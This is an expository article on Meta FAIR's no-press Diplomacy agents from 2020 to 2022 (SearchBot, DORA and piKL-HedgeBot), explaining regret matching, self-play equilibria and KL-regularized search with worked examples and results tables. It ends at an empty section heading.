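# Meta FAIR's no-press Diplomacy agents and how they led to CICERO, 2020 to 2022

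## The game of Diplomacy and the first learning agents

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Allan Calhamer designed it in 1954 and published it in 1959. Each player commands the armies and fleets of one great power. Between turns, players negotiate in private and make deals, which they often break. AI researchers have worked on the game since the 1980s because players need each other's help to get far, even though each wants to win alone. Between 2020 and 2022, a small group at FAIR, the AI research laboratory of Facebook (Meta since 2021), built a series of agents for no-press Diplomacy, a version in which players cannot talk to each other. Parts of those agents went into CICERO, a 2022 agent that also negotiated in English.

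### Board, orders and support

The map has 75 provinces, 34 of them supply centers. Each power starts with three or four centers and one unit for each. A player who captures a center may build another unit, and a player who loses one must disband a unit. Whoever reaches 18 centers, a majority, wins. The game has no dice, so the players' orders alone determine the outcome.

On a movement turn, every player writes one order for each unit, and all players reveal their orders at once. A unit may hold its province, move to a neighboring one, support another unit, or, if it is a fleet at sea, convoy an army. The full set of orders a player submits in a turn is that player's action. All units are equally strong and a province has room for only one, so a unit can dislodge an unsupported defender only if another unit supports its attack.

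*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy, and Germany orders its army in Munich to the same place. The two bounce, and Burgundy stays empty. If France's unit in Marseille supports the move from Paris, France has two units' strength against one and gets in. Germany then needs Italy's help to keep France out. If Italy attacks Marseille from Piedmont, the attack cuts the support, and the two armies bounce as before.

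A unit can also support another power's unit, which is how allies help each other on the board. The support order has to name the exact move, so an order to support the army in Paris into Burgundy does nothing if that army goes elsewhere.

In full-press Diplomacy, players can coordinate in private conversation. No-press players need each other just as much but cannot talk, so they use their orders as signals. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains that a support order for a foreign unit can propose an alliance, and a threatening placement of units can declare war. The paper also reports how often support for a foreign unit was decisive, meaning that the attack or defense would have failed without it. This was true of 23.6% of such supports in human games with private talk, and 7.7% in no-press games. People offered foreign support about equally often in both, at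 a little over 14% of all support orders, but without talk they were less able to match it to what the other player needed.

A second difficulty is the number of possible actions. A unit has about 26 legal orders on average, so a player with three units has some 17,600 actions and a player with 17 units has around 10<sup>24</sup>. Chess offers fewer than a hundred legal moves in a turn. Anthony and colleagues estimate that the seven players together have about 10<sup>46</sup> combinations of actions in the median movement turn. No program can list and compare them all. It also can't safely judge orders one by one, since a support order may be worthless or decisive depending on what another unit does.

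### Scoring and the 1v6 test

Many games have no outright winner, because the other players tend to combine against a leader until everyone agrees to a draw. The FAIR papers mostly divide the points of a draw by the sum-of-squares rule. If player *i* owns $C_i$ centers at the end, the score is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

An outright winner takes the whole point. Suppose instead that nobody wins and four players survive with 10, 8, 8 and 8 centers. The squares are 100, 64, 64 and 64, which add up to 292, so the leader gets 100/292, about 34%, and the others get about 22% each. An equal split would give each player 25%. The rule therefore rewards a player for being ahead even when a win is out of reach.

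To compare two agents, researchers usually let one copy of the first play against six copies of the second and average its score over many games. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), FAIR's first paper on the game, calls this the 1v6 setting. If the agents are equally strong, the single copy should average 1/7, or about 14.3%. The result of the reverse match, with six copies of the first agent and one of the second, cannot be inferred from this one, because an agent can be strong when six copies of it play and mediocre when only one does.

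### Equilibrium, and what self-play guarantees

A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each position. The probabilities matter in a game of simultaneous orders, because opponents can prepare for a player who always does the same thing. Hold the policies of six players fixed, and the seventh player's best response is the policy with the highest expected score against them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest:

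$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

Here $V_i$ is player *i*'s expected score and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies. Exploitability measures the distance from this condition. In the definition of Gray and colleagues it is the gain a player would make by switching to a best response, averaged over the *N* players:

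$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left( \max_{\pi_i^*} V_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \right).$$

Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium. In Diplomacy nobody can compute an exact best response, so researchers train an opponent to exploit the agent and report how well it does. The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a stronger opponent might exploit the agent more.

Self-play means training an agent on games against copies of itself. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) states that sound self-play methods converge to an equilibrium in such games, and that in a balanced game a player who follows the equilibrium does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Even the opponent's best response gives the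 player an even result on average, and any worse response improves the player's result. The agent therefore doesn't need to know anything about its opponent. Programs used self-play to reach superhuman strength in chess and Go without studying human games.

The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy offers in two-player zero-sum games does not hold with seven players. Scores in Diplomacy still add up to one, but the points one opponent loses may go to another opponent. An equilibrium also ensures only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so two neighbors may still gain by changing together. A worse problem for an agent that has to cooperate is that there can be many equilibria, and how well its strategy works depends on which one the others are playing.

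In a simple coordination game, two allies attacking a common neighbor must each choose plan A or plan B without consulting the other. If their choices match, the attack succeeds and both score 1. Otherwise, both score 0. Both playing A is an equilibrium, since either ally would lose by switching alone, and so is both playing B. (In a third equilibrium, each tosses a coin, and the attack succeeds only half the time.) Self-play will settle on A or B depending on how training happened to begin. An agent that settles on A has a perfect record against its own copies and an exploitability of zero, but it fails every time in a community where everyone plays B. A newcomer has to know which plan is in use and can't work that out from the payoffs.

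*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes this structure in the game's support orders. Two allies have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports, and each arrangement may be stable on its own. More computing power does not help with this. The 2022 paper uses language as an example, since an agent that learned to communicate purely through self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English.

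Self-play can still work with more than two players. Pluribus, a 2019 program, beat professionals at six-player poker with a strategy it had learned through self-play. Anthony and colleagues point out that poker players often fold until only two are left, and that the rules forbid collusion. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) supports this explanation with experiments on Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. The strategies learned there through self-play came close to those of a set of separate two-player games. Diplomacy lacks this structure because alliances are central to it.

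### Regret matching

FAIR's first two agents looked for an equilibrium of the current turn with a procedure called regret matching. Give each player a short list of actions, and let some function estimate the score that follows from any combination of them. The procedure then plays the turn over and over in simulation. For each action it keeps a running total, the regret, of how much better the player would have done with that action than with the mixture it actually used. In the next round it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets:

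$$\pi_i^t(a) = \frac{\max\{0, R_i^t(a)\}}{\sum_{a'} \max\{0, R_i^t(a')\}}.$$

If no regret is positive, all actions get the same probability. If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the positive regrets sum to 4, and the actions get probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

Next, every player draws an action, and the procedure updates the regrets. Suppose the three actions would have been worth 2, 6 and 4 points against the actions the other players drew. The mixture was worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 points. Each regret changes by its action's worth minus 3, so the new regrets are 2, 4 and −1, and the next probabilities are 1/3, 2/3 and 0. The third action still has probability 0 because its regret is negative, but that regret has risen by 1.

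Drawing one action per player reduces the computation needed. With 50 actions for each of seven players, a round requires about 350 evaluations, while comparing all combinations would take 780 billion.

In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the policies that regret matching produces over all rounds converges to a Nash equilibrium. With more players, the guarantee is weaker. The record of joint play converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others follow the record. Such a record can contain coordination that players acting independently would not reproduce. *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2020) notes that most theorists believe no efficient algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium for three or more players. Researchers therefore had to test whether regret matching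 would give good play in Diplomacy.

### DipNet

Until 2019 the best Diplomacy programs followed hand-written rules. Paquette and colleagues, at Mila in Montreal and the University of Michigan, collected 156,468 human games. Most were full-press games with the messages removed, and about 33,000 were no-press. They trained a neural network, DipNet, to predict the players' orders. This kind of training is called imitation learning, and it produces an imitation policy.

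DipNet takes as input the board position and the orders of the last movement turn, which show who has been helping or attacking whom. Its layers pass information between neighboring provinces. It then chooses orders one unit at a time, basing each on the orders before it, while a filter removes illegal ones. This avoids having to list every possible action. For a player with 17 units, the network makes 17 choices among a few dozen orders instead of one choice among 10<sup>24</sup> actions.

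When the network could see the human's own earlier orders for the turn, it predicted the next one correctly 61.3% of the time. It got a player's complete action right in 23.5% of cases. That was enough to beat the rule-based programs clearly. One DipNet won 28.9% of its games against six copies of Albert, the strongest of them, while one Albert won 5.8% against six DipNets. (These are outright wins, not sum-of-squares scores.)

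The team then tried to improve DipNet through reinforcement learning. Copies of the network played each other for about a million steps, with rewards for capturing centers and for the final result. In a mixed tournament, the new version rated no higher than the imitation-trained one, at 27.4 against 28.1. After self-play, the agent gave more of its supports to foreign units, 9.1% compared with 7.4% before, but the share of those supports that were decisive fell from 10.2% to 5.3%.

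The evidence that self-play training reduced effective support is stronger than the evidence that it hurt DipNet's results. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the self-play version does worse against a population of human-imitating agents, but the 1v6 results do not quite match that claim. One self-play DipNet playing against six imitation DipNets won 14.0% of games in the original test and scored 18.9% in a later test by Gray and colleagues. An equal share among seven players would be about 14.3%.

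### Best response policy iteration

Anthony and colleagues, at DeepMind, got much more out of reinforcement learning. They also began with networks that imitate human games: a policy, and a value function that estimates a player's final result from a position. To improve on the policy they used a step called sampled best response:

1. Draw a few joint actions for the six opponents from a base policy.
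2. Draw a set of candidate actions for the player from a candidate policy.
3. Work out the position that follows from each pairing, and let the value function score it.
4. Play the candidate with the best average.

The search looks one turn ahead and considers only actions that a network already rates as plausible. The agents play many games this way, new networks learn to predict the chosen actions and the results, and the cycle repeats.

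If each generation responds only to the latest one, training can run in circles, as it would in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's strongest variant in direct matches, FPPI-2, therefore responds to opponents drawn from all earlier generations. A win scored 1 point, which survivors shared equally if time ran out. A single DipNet scored 0.8% against six copies of FPPI-2. The margin was far smaller in the other direction, where one FPPI-2 scored 19.4% against six DipNets. The agents could still be exploited, and the strongest exploiters reached 48%.

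The choice of candidate policy turned out to matter a great deal. The team tried drawing candidates from the original imitation network, from the latest network in training, or half from each. Averaged over the other settings, one agent scored as follows:

| Source of candidate actions | Against six DipNets | Against six of DeepMind's trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network only | 25.5% | 9.3% |
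| Half imitation, half latest | 21.4% | 15.5% |
| Latest network only | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Agents trained only on their own candidate moves did no better among DipNets than another DipNet would have. They had still learned, since a lone DipNet scored only 1.6% against six of them. Anthony and colleagues suggest that human candidate moves kept the policy close to DipNet's style of play and therefore compatible with it. The comparison used DipNet as a stand-in for people and included no human players.

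FAIR reused the network trained on human games and the sampling of plausible actions. Its first agent, SearchBot, replaced the best response with an equilibrium that it recomputed every turn using regret matching.

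## SearchBot and DORA: search on human data, then self-play without it (2020–2021)

Gray and colleagues presented SearchBot in 2020. It uses a network derived from DipNet. The network learned its imitation policy from 46,148 games on webdiplomacy.net and also learned to estimate each player's final sum-of-squares score from a position.

Paquette and colleagues had trained DipNet only on players who ended a game with at least seven centers, which suits an agent that copies what it has seen. A search also has to predict what losing players will do, so Gray and colleagues instead trained on the moves of players with above-average ratings, regardless of how their games ended.

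### One turn of SearchBot

1. The imitation policy proposes actions for all seven players. SearchBot usually keeps five candidates per unit, so a player with four units gets the 20 actions that the policy rates most likely.
2. To score a combination of seven actions, one per player, the program carries them out and lets the imitation policy play for everyone over the next two or three movement turns. This short simulation is a rollout. The value function then estimates each player's final score from the position reached.
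3. Regret matching uses these scores to find an approximate equilibrium of the current turn. It runs for 256 to 4,096 rounds.
4. SearchBot draws an action from its own part of the equilibrium and submits it.

This takes 2 to 20 minutes on one GPU. The search is one-ply, meaning that it varies only the moves in the current turn and simulates later turns with every player, including SearchBot, following the imitation policy.

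Gray and colleagues print one run of the search for the opening turn, with eight candidate sets of orders per player. Turkey's three leading candidates all move the fleet to the Black Sea and an army to Bulgaria, and differ only in the order for the army in Smyrna. The imitation policy gives a 62% probability to moving that army to Constantinople and 25% to moving it to Armenia, next to the Russian center of Sevastopol. After 512 rounds of regret matching, Constantinople has fallen to 3% and Armenia has risen to 83%, although their estimated scores are 12.8% and 13.8%. Because a difference of one percentage point can reverse which move the policy prefers, the search depends heavily on good value estimates.

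SearchBot's method came from poker. Noam Brown, one of its four creators, had built the poker program Pluribus with Tuomas Sandholm, and Pluribus also used regret matching to compute approximate equilibria. SearchBot also followed poker programs in playing the policy from the last round of regret matching instead of the average over all rounds. In theory, only the average approaches an equilibrium. But opponents don't know which random numbers a particular run used, so to them the agent's play looks like an average over the last rounds of all possible runs. Gray and colleagues checked this on the opening turn, where the last-round policy of a single run had an exploitability of 0.0088 and the average of 1,024 such policies had an exploitability of 0.0004.

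### SearchBot against people and programs

On webdiplomacy.net, SearchBot played 116 anonymous games against humans and averaged a score of 26.6% ± 3.2% (here and below, ± gives one standard error), compared with 14.3% for an average player. It won 16 games, drew 43 and lost 57. The site's rating system, which accounts for opponents' strength, ranked it 17th of 901 no-press players. Most of these games divided a draw's points equally among the survivors, although SearchBot had learned to aim for the sum-of-squares score. It would have averaged 30.9% if the same games had been scored that way.

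The team fixed serious bugs, improved the algorithm and updated the network during the three months in which the 116 games were played. The 26.6% average therefore covers several versions of the program, and the last one may well have performed better than that.

Matches against other programs isolate the effect of search more clearly. Gray and colleagues included BRBot, which picks from the same kind of candidate list but plays a best response, assuming the other six players follow the imitation policy.

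| One agent | Against six DipNets | Against six imitation policies | Against six BRBots | Against six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 20.2% | – | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| BRBot | 67.3% | 69.3% | – | 11.1% |
| SearchBot | 51.1% | 52.7% | 17.2% | – |

With the same network, search raised the score against six DipNets from 20.2% to 51.1%. BRBot scored even higher against opponents that behaved as it predicted but did poorly against ones that also searched, so which of the two agents is preferable depends on who they play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports games in which all seven players were drawn at random from a pool of eight agents, half of them networks without search. BRBot averaged 16.1% in these games and SearchBot 13.4%. An agent that used SearchBot's method with newer networks averaged 31.3%,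 so the networks also mattered a great deal.

Gray and colleagues also tested whether people could learn to beat SearchBot by playing it repeatedly. They invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to play alone against six copies of each agent. Over 35 games per agent, the experts' average score was 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the imitation policy and 5.7% against SearchBot. All their points against SearchBot came from the five games they played as France, where they averaged 40%, the equivalent of two outright wins. This is good evidence that SearchBot was hard to exploit, though five games per power are too few to say whether the results as France reflected a real weakness.

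A trained exploiter did much better, but against a clone of SearchBot. SearchBot itself took at least a minute per turn, too slow for the number of games an exploiter needs for training, so the team trained a network to copy its moves without searching and trained the exploiter against six copies of that network. The exploiter scored at least 42%, compared with at least 54% for one trained against the imitation policy. The clone was weaker than SearchBot, so Gray and colleagues are probably right that SearchBot itself was less exploitable, but nobody measured by how much.

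SearchBot played worst in endgames. When one player was about to win, the others had to stop fighting each other, but SearchBot sometimes kept attacking neighbors whose help it needed. In some of these positions, the team found that the candidate list contained no action that could have prevented the loss. The list grows in proportion to the number of units, while the number of possible actions grows exponentially, so late in the game the list covers a much smaller share of those actions.

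Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of the games and scored them from 2 to 10 out of 10. In one, SearchBot as Austria could have won by taking St. Petersburg, which England left badly defended for four turns in a row. The attack required one army to move and three others to support it correctly, and SearchBot missed it every time. Goff thought any decent human player would have won.

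### Deep Nash value iteration

SearchBot's search often finds a better policy than the network's, but the network isn't trained on that policy, so the agent starts the next turn with the same candidates and value function. Gray and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting several next steps, including combining the search with reinforcement learning. Three of the four researchers, including Bakhtin, did this the next year with David Wu. They called the result DORA, for "Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration", and trained it without any human games.

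DORA has a value network and a proposal network, which suggests candidate actions. Both begin knowing nothing about the game. In each position of a self-play game, the program draws 250 actions for a player from the proposal network and keeps at most the 50 likeliest. Regret matching then finds an approximate equilibrium, σ, among the candidates, with the value network scoring the positions one turn later. The results serve as training targets for both networks. The proposal network learns to suggest the actions that σ uses, and the value network moves toward the average worth of the positions to which σ leads:

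$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V(s) + \alpha\Big(r(s) + \gamma\sum_{a}\sigma(a)\,V(f(s,a))\Big).$$

Here *s* is the position, *a* is a joint action of all the players, and *f(s,a)* is the position that follows. The reward *r* is the points earned when the game ends, γ can discount later points, and α sets the step size. Suppose the network values a position at 20% for Germany, and equilibrium play leads equally often to positions valued at 30% and 24%. The target is their average, 27%. With α at 0.1 and no discount, the estimate rises to 20.7%. Over many games, these updates carry information about how games end back to earlier positions.

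Bakhtin and colleagues call the procedure deep Nash value iteration. It resembles AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, but replaces AlphaZero's tree search with a one-turn equilibrium calculation. They prove that an exact version, which considers every legal action and stores a value for every position, converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but they have no such proof for seven players.

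### The double-oracle step

If the proposal network gives a good action a very low probability, the action never becomes a candidate, and the network never learns that it is good. Bakhtin and colleagues saw this happen in a game between an earlier version of the agent and a human. The agent, playing France, had an army deep in Austrian territory and rated its position highly. Exactly two of Austria's more than four million legal actions would dislodge the army and cut off its retreat to the east. The human soon found one of them, which a random draw would do about once in two million tries.

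Double oracle is an older method for games with too many actions to solve at once. It solves the game for a small set of actions, looks for each player's best reply among all actions, adds that reply to the set and solves again. It stops when no player has a better reply. Diplomacy has too many actions to check them all, so DORA checks a pool of 1,000 in training and 10,000 in play. To fill the pool, DORA takes an action that is likely under the current equilibrium, picks a random place on the map, and gives random new legal orders to the player's units next to that place, leaving all other orders unchanged.

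A small change to a good action is far more likely to be good than a random action, and orders that depend on each other, such as an attack and its support, usually belong to neighboring units. In tests on two-player Diplomacy, the trained agent reached 927 Elo without double oracle, 956 with double oracle using a pool of purely random actions, and 1,023 with double oracle using local changes. The 96-point lead of the local-change version over the agent without double oracle corresponds to winning about 63% of games. The final version of DORA proposed the right Austrian action without a double-oracle search during play.

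### France vs. Austria

Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA in France vs. Austria, a popular two-player variant on the usual map. The variant has as huge a number of actions as full Diplomacy but no alliances, and the theory of self-play applies because the game is zero-sum. Five leading players of the variant, one of them ranked first on webdiplomacy.net, played 26 games against DORA after as much practice as they liked. DORA won all 13 games as Austria, the easier side, and averaged 73% as France. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck.

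The correction adjusts for luck in DORA's own random choices. Suppose DORA chooses between two actions with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and they are worth 2 and −3 against the opponent's actual move. Its expected value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, so if DORA draws the first action, it is lucky by 2 points. The team estimated this luck for every turn and subtracted the total from the result.

DORA was superhuman in this variant but far from an equilibrium. No opponent can average more than 50% against an equilibrium strategy when playing both sides equally often. Bakhtin and colleagues started an exploiter from DORA's own networks and continued training it against a fixed DORA, whose probabilities it could estimate each turn. The exploiter won 90.5% of the time, or 85.8% when DORA also used double oracle during play. No human opponent had such access, and beating one fixed agent is easier than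 becoming hard for any opponent to beat. The result still matters for the seven-player game, where DORA had a harder task.

### Seven players

Seven-player games last four to five times as long, and computing each equilibrium takes about three times as much work. For the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues therefore used a smaller network and left out double oracle in the first stage of training. They also trained a second agent, HumanDNVI-NPU (short for "deep Nash value iteration, no proposal update"), starting from networks trained on human games. During its training games, a frozen imitation policy supplied the candidates. A new proposal network learned from the results, but the agent used it only after training.

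| One agent | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

HumanDNVI-NPU was clearly the best of the three among agents built on human data. Its newer type of network does not explain this, since SearchBot with the same type of network scored only 13.9% against six original SearchBots. A lone SearchBot scored almost nothing against six DORAs, yet a lone DORA scored below an equal share against six SearchBots. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained DORA again from a different random start. One copy of the first DORA scored 7.5% ± 1.0% against six of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% ± 0.7% against six of the first.

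### Incompatible or simply weak?

Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play led DORA to an equilibrium very different from the human one, and that its two runs may have reached different equilibria. Two allies have the same problem when each settles on a plan without consulting the other. The obvious alternative explanation is that DORA was not very good at seven-player Diplomacy.

Differences in strength alone do not explain these results. If they did, the stronger of two agents should score at least 14.3% as the lone outsider. Neither run of DORA reached that score against the other, and DORA and HumanDNVI-NPU scored only 2.2% and 3.2% as outsiders against each other. Jacob and colleagues explain that a 1v6 match tests whether one outsider can invade a group. No agent the team tried could invade a group of six DORAs, which would be unlikely if DORA were a weak player.

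The same scores could also result from poor play in unfamiliar positions. DORA's value network had only seen positions that arise when DORA plays itself, so against other agents it may have misjudged positions and blundered, even where no cooperation was needed. Two agents with this weakness would both do badly as outsiders, whether or not either had reached an equilibrium. Nobody measured how exploitable the seven-player DORA was, but the two-player version was very exploitable, even though it had a larger network and self-play has stronger theoretical support in two-player games.

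Some evidence suggests that DORA's poor results were partly due to ordinary weakness. The team trained an agent from scratch without double oracle, then briefly continued training with it. The agent's score against six SearchBots rose from 3.5% to 8.0%, so it had been doing badly at least partly because good actions were missing from those it considered. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues asked three expert players to judge games that DORA had played against people, without telling them which agent was which. All three rated DORA poorly. One thought it misjudged what humans were likely to do, which fits the earlier explanation, but another saw "easily avoidable blunders even when working alone".

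A lack of training is a less plausible explanation for the results of the agents that started from human data. HumanDNVI-NPU's score against six SearchBots fell from a peak of 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. A version that updated its proposals during training scored 18.6% after 300,000 updates. More self-play seems to have made these agents play less like their human-like opponents, although this too could mean either that they developed new conventions or that they became worse at handling human-like positions.

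Two runs give only one pair of agents to compare. That is enough to show that the same method can produce agents that do badly when they play together, but not how often this happens or how many different styles of play exist. The paper also reports no games between the second run and SearchBot or any other common opponent, so it is unclear whether the two runs were equally strong. The 2022 paper nevertheless describes them as equally well trained agents in incompatible equilibria, which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows. There is good evidence that the agents were incompatible, but the claim that they had reached equilibria is a plausible guess. Going further would require more runs and a count of how often DORA's failures came from mismatched support orders and how often from tactical errors.

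Either explanation is a reason to keep human data in the training of an agent meant to play with people. HumanDNVI-NPU did so by freezing the source of its candidate moves and stopping training early. But its search still chose among those moves by estimated score alone and did not factor in how likely a human was to play them.

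## piKL: search kept close to human play (2021–2022)

A network that imitates people predicts their moves well but usually plays worse than they do. Maia1900, a chess network trained on games between players rated 1900 to 1999 on the website Lichess, plays 100 to 300 rating points below them at all but the fastest time controls. A player 200 rating points weaker than an opponent can expect to score about a quarter of the points in a match. Go networks that imitate professionals reach only mid-expert level. Jacob and colleagues mention an impression among Go players that these networks play well for a while and then blunder in ways that a human of their level would not.

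Search and self-play have the opposite fault of making agents play less like people. To measure this in Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues kept 226 no-press games out of training and calculated top-1 accuracy, which is how often an agent's most likely order for a unit matched the human's. DORA reached 29.1% and HumanDNVI-NPU 37.8%. The imitation policy's accuracy appears only on a graph whose scale runs from 40% to 52.5%, so it was clearly higher than both. Search with ordinary regret matching also predicted human orders less well than the imitation policy.

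Athul Paul Jacob, David Wu and Gabriele Farina, working with the FAIR team, looked for a search method that would improve on the imitation policy while staying close to it. They called the method piKL-hedge, short for "policy-regularized hedge", and the agent piKL-HedgeBot.

### A penalty for departing from human play

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one policy departs from another. Here π is the agent's policy and τ is the anchor policy, the network trained on human games:

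$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

For each action, the formula compares the two probabilities on a logarithmic scale, then averages the results, weighting each action by how often the agent plays it. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the agent always plays an action to which the anchor gives 10%, the divergence is log 10, about 2.3. At 1% it is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the anchor's probability approaches zero. Never playing a move that people often play raises the divergence much less. An agent that always picks one of two moves that people play equally often has a divergence of only 0.7.

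Each player in the search then maximizes expected score minus λ times the divergence:

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

With a large λ the agent plays much like the anchor, and with a λ of zero it cares only about score. If the opponents' play is held fixed, every action has a fixed value *Q(a)*, and the best policy has a simple form:

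$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose action X is worth 0.20 and people play it 90% of the time, while action Y is worth 0.22 and people play it 10% of the time.

| λ | Probability of X | Probability of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.001 | almost 0 | almost 100% |

At λ = 0.01, the mixture in the table has an expected score of 0.209 and a penalty of 0.004, for a net score of 0.205. Always playing Y would score 0.220 with a penalty of 0.023, for a net score of 0.197. Copying the anchor scores 0.202 with no penalty. Y becomes the more likely action only when its advantage in value exceeds λ × log 9, or about 2.2λ.

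The same arithmetic applies to SearchBot's opening as Turkey, where an estimated advantage of one percentage point led it to favor a 25% move over a 62% move. With those estimates and λ = 0.1, the more common human move would still be more than twice as likely as the other. At λ = 0.001, the agent would almost always choose the less common one.

### The piKL-hedge update

In a real search, the opponents' policies change from round to round, so the values change too. Regret matching and hedge are two ways to handle this. Hedge makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its regret, so even an action with negative regret keeps some probability. With regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the basic form of hedge gives 88%, 12% and a little under 1%, while regret matching gives 75%, 25% and 0.

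In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote hedge in terms of *Q*, the average score an action would have earned over the rounds so far:

$$\pi_i^t(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i^{t-1}(a)}{\kappa_{t-1}}\right).$$

The temperature κ shrinks as the search goes on. While it is high, hedge spreads its play widely, and as it falls, small differences in average score matter more. Using averages instead of regrets makes no difference to the probabilities, because a player's regrets in any round all subtract the same amount. piKL-hedge adds the anchor to the formula:

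$$\pi_i^t(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right).$$

An action that people rarely play has a very negative log τ and needs a higher average score to compensate. As κ approaches zero, the update becomes the formula from the example, anchor probability times exp(value/λ). Regret matching has no log τ term, so once an action was on SearchBot's candidate list, its popularity with humans no longer mattered.

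On each turn, piKL-HedgeBot takes up to 30 likely actions per player from the imitation policy and runs 512 rounds of this update. The penalty applies to all seven simulated players, so the simulated opponents also play much as people do. The agent then plays its average policy over all rounds, whereas SearchBot played its policy from the last round.

The team also improved the networks. Exchanging two powers' units, centers and home centers changes only the names in the game, so each training position can appear in 5,040 versions, one for each ordering of the seven powers. A new value network learned to predict the old network's estimate after a short rollout, so the agent no longer needed rollouts during play.

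### The two theorems

Jacob and colleagues prove that piKL-hedge stays near the anchor in any game, with any number of players. As the number of rounds grows, the divergence of a player's average policy from the anchor falls to at most *D*/λ, where *D* is the range of the player's possible scores. For scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, this bound is 10, which is loose enough to let an agent always play an action that people choose once in 22,000 turns. Researchers therefore have to test whether the agent actually plays like people.

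The other theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games. In these, the average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game without the penalty. Neither player could gain more than λβ by switching policies, where β is the logarithm of one over the anchor's smallest probability. If the rarest action has an anchor probability of 1 in 1,000, β is 6.9, and the possible gain is at most 0.7 percentage points of score at λ = 0.001 but 69 points at λ = 0.1. The paper's introduction describes convergence to an equilibrium without mentioning the two-player restriction, but the proof does not extend to seven-player Diplomacy.

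If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the method finds a quantal response equilibrium, an older model in which imperfect players choose an action exponentially less often the worse it is. piKL-hedge extends this model by also making actions more likely if people tend to play them.

### Results in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues compared piKL-HedgeBot with two agents that used the same networks but no penalty. HedgeBot searched with the standard hedge algorithm. RMBot used regret matching and was essentially SearchBot with better networks.

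| Agent | One agent against six imitation policies | One imitation policy against six of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 2.5% |
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| piKL-HedgeBot, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| HedgeBot | 46.5% | 1.5% |
| RMBot | 46.2% | 1.4% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy, and this accuracy held for players of all ratings. It scored 21.1%, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. At λ = 0.001, it scored higher than both agents that had no penalty and was about six percentage points more accurate at predicting human orders. Hedge and regret matching scored almost the same, so the improvement came from the penalty, not the change of method.

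The penalty restrains the agent from seeking score, yet it raised the score, probably in part because it made the simulated opponents more realistic. They were especially realistic in these matches because the six opponents were copies of the anchor policy. The penalty may also stop the agent from acting on small differences in estimated value that are only errors. The experiments did not separate the two effects.

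Games with mixed opponents are a harder test. In Jacob and colleagues' mixed pool of eight agents, piKL-HedgeBot at λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% ± 0.7% and RMBot 31.3% ± 0.7%. That gap could easily be chance, and piKL-HedgeBot did not outscore RMBot at any of the four other values of λ the team tested. At λ = 0.1, where it best matched human play, it averaged 15.6% to RMBot's 36.8%. The penalty made search much more human-like without weakening it, but an agent that predicted people as well as the imitation policy did was still far weaker than one that searched without the penalty.

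One piKL-HedgeBot at λ = 0.001 scored 16.6% against six of the original SearchBots, and 20.3% when it used SearchBot's more compute-intensive search settings. No people played in these games. The accuracy test used human moves, but no one had tested whether the agent would score better against human opponents.

### Chess, Go and Hanabi

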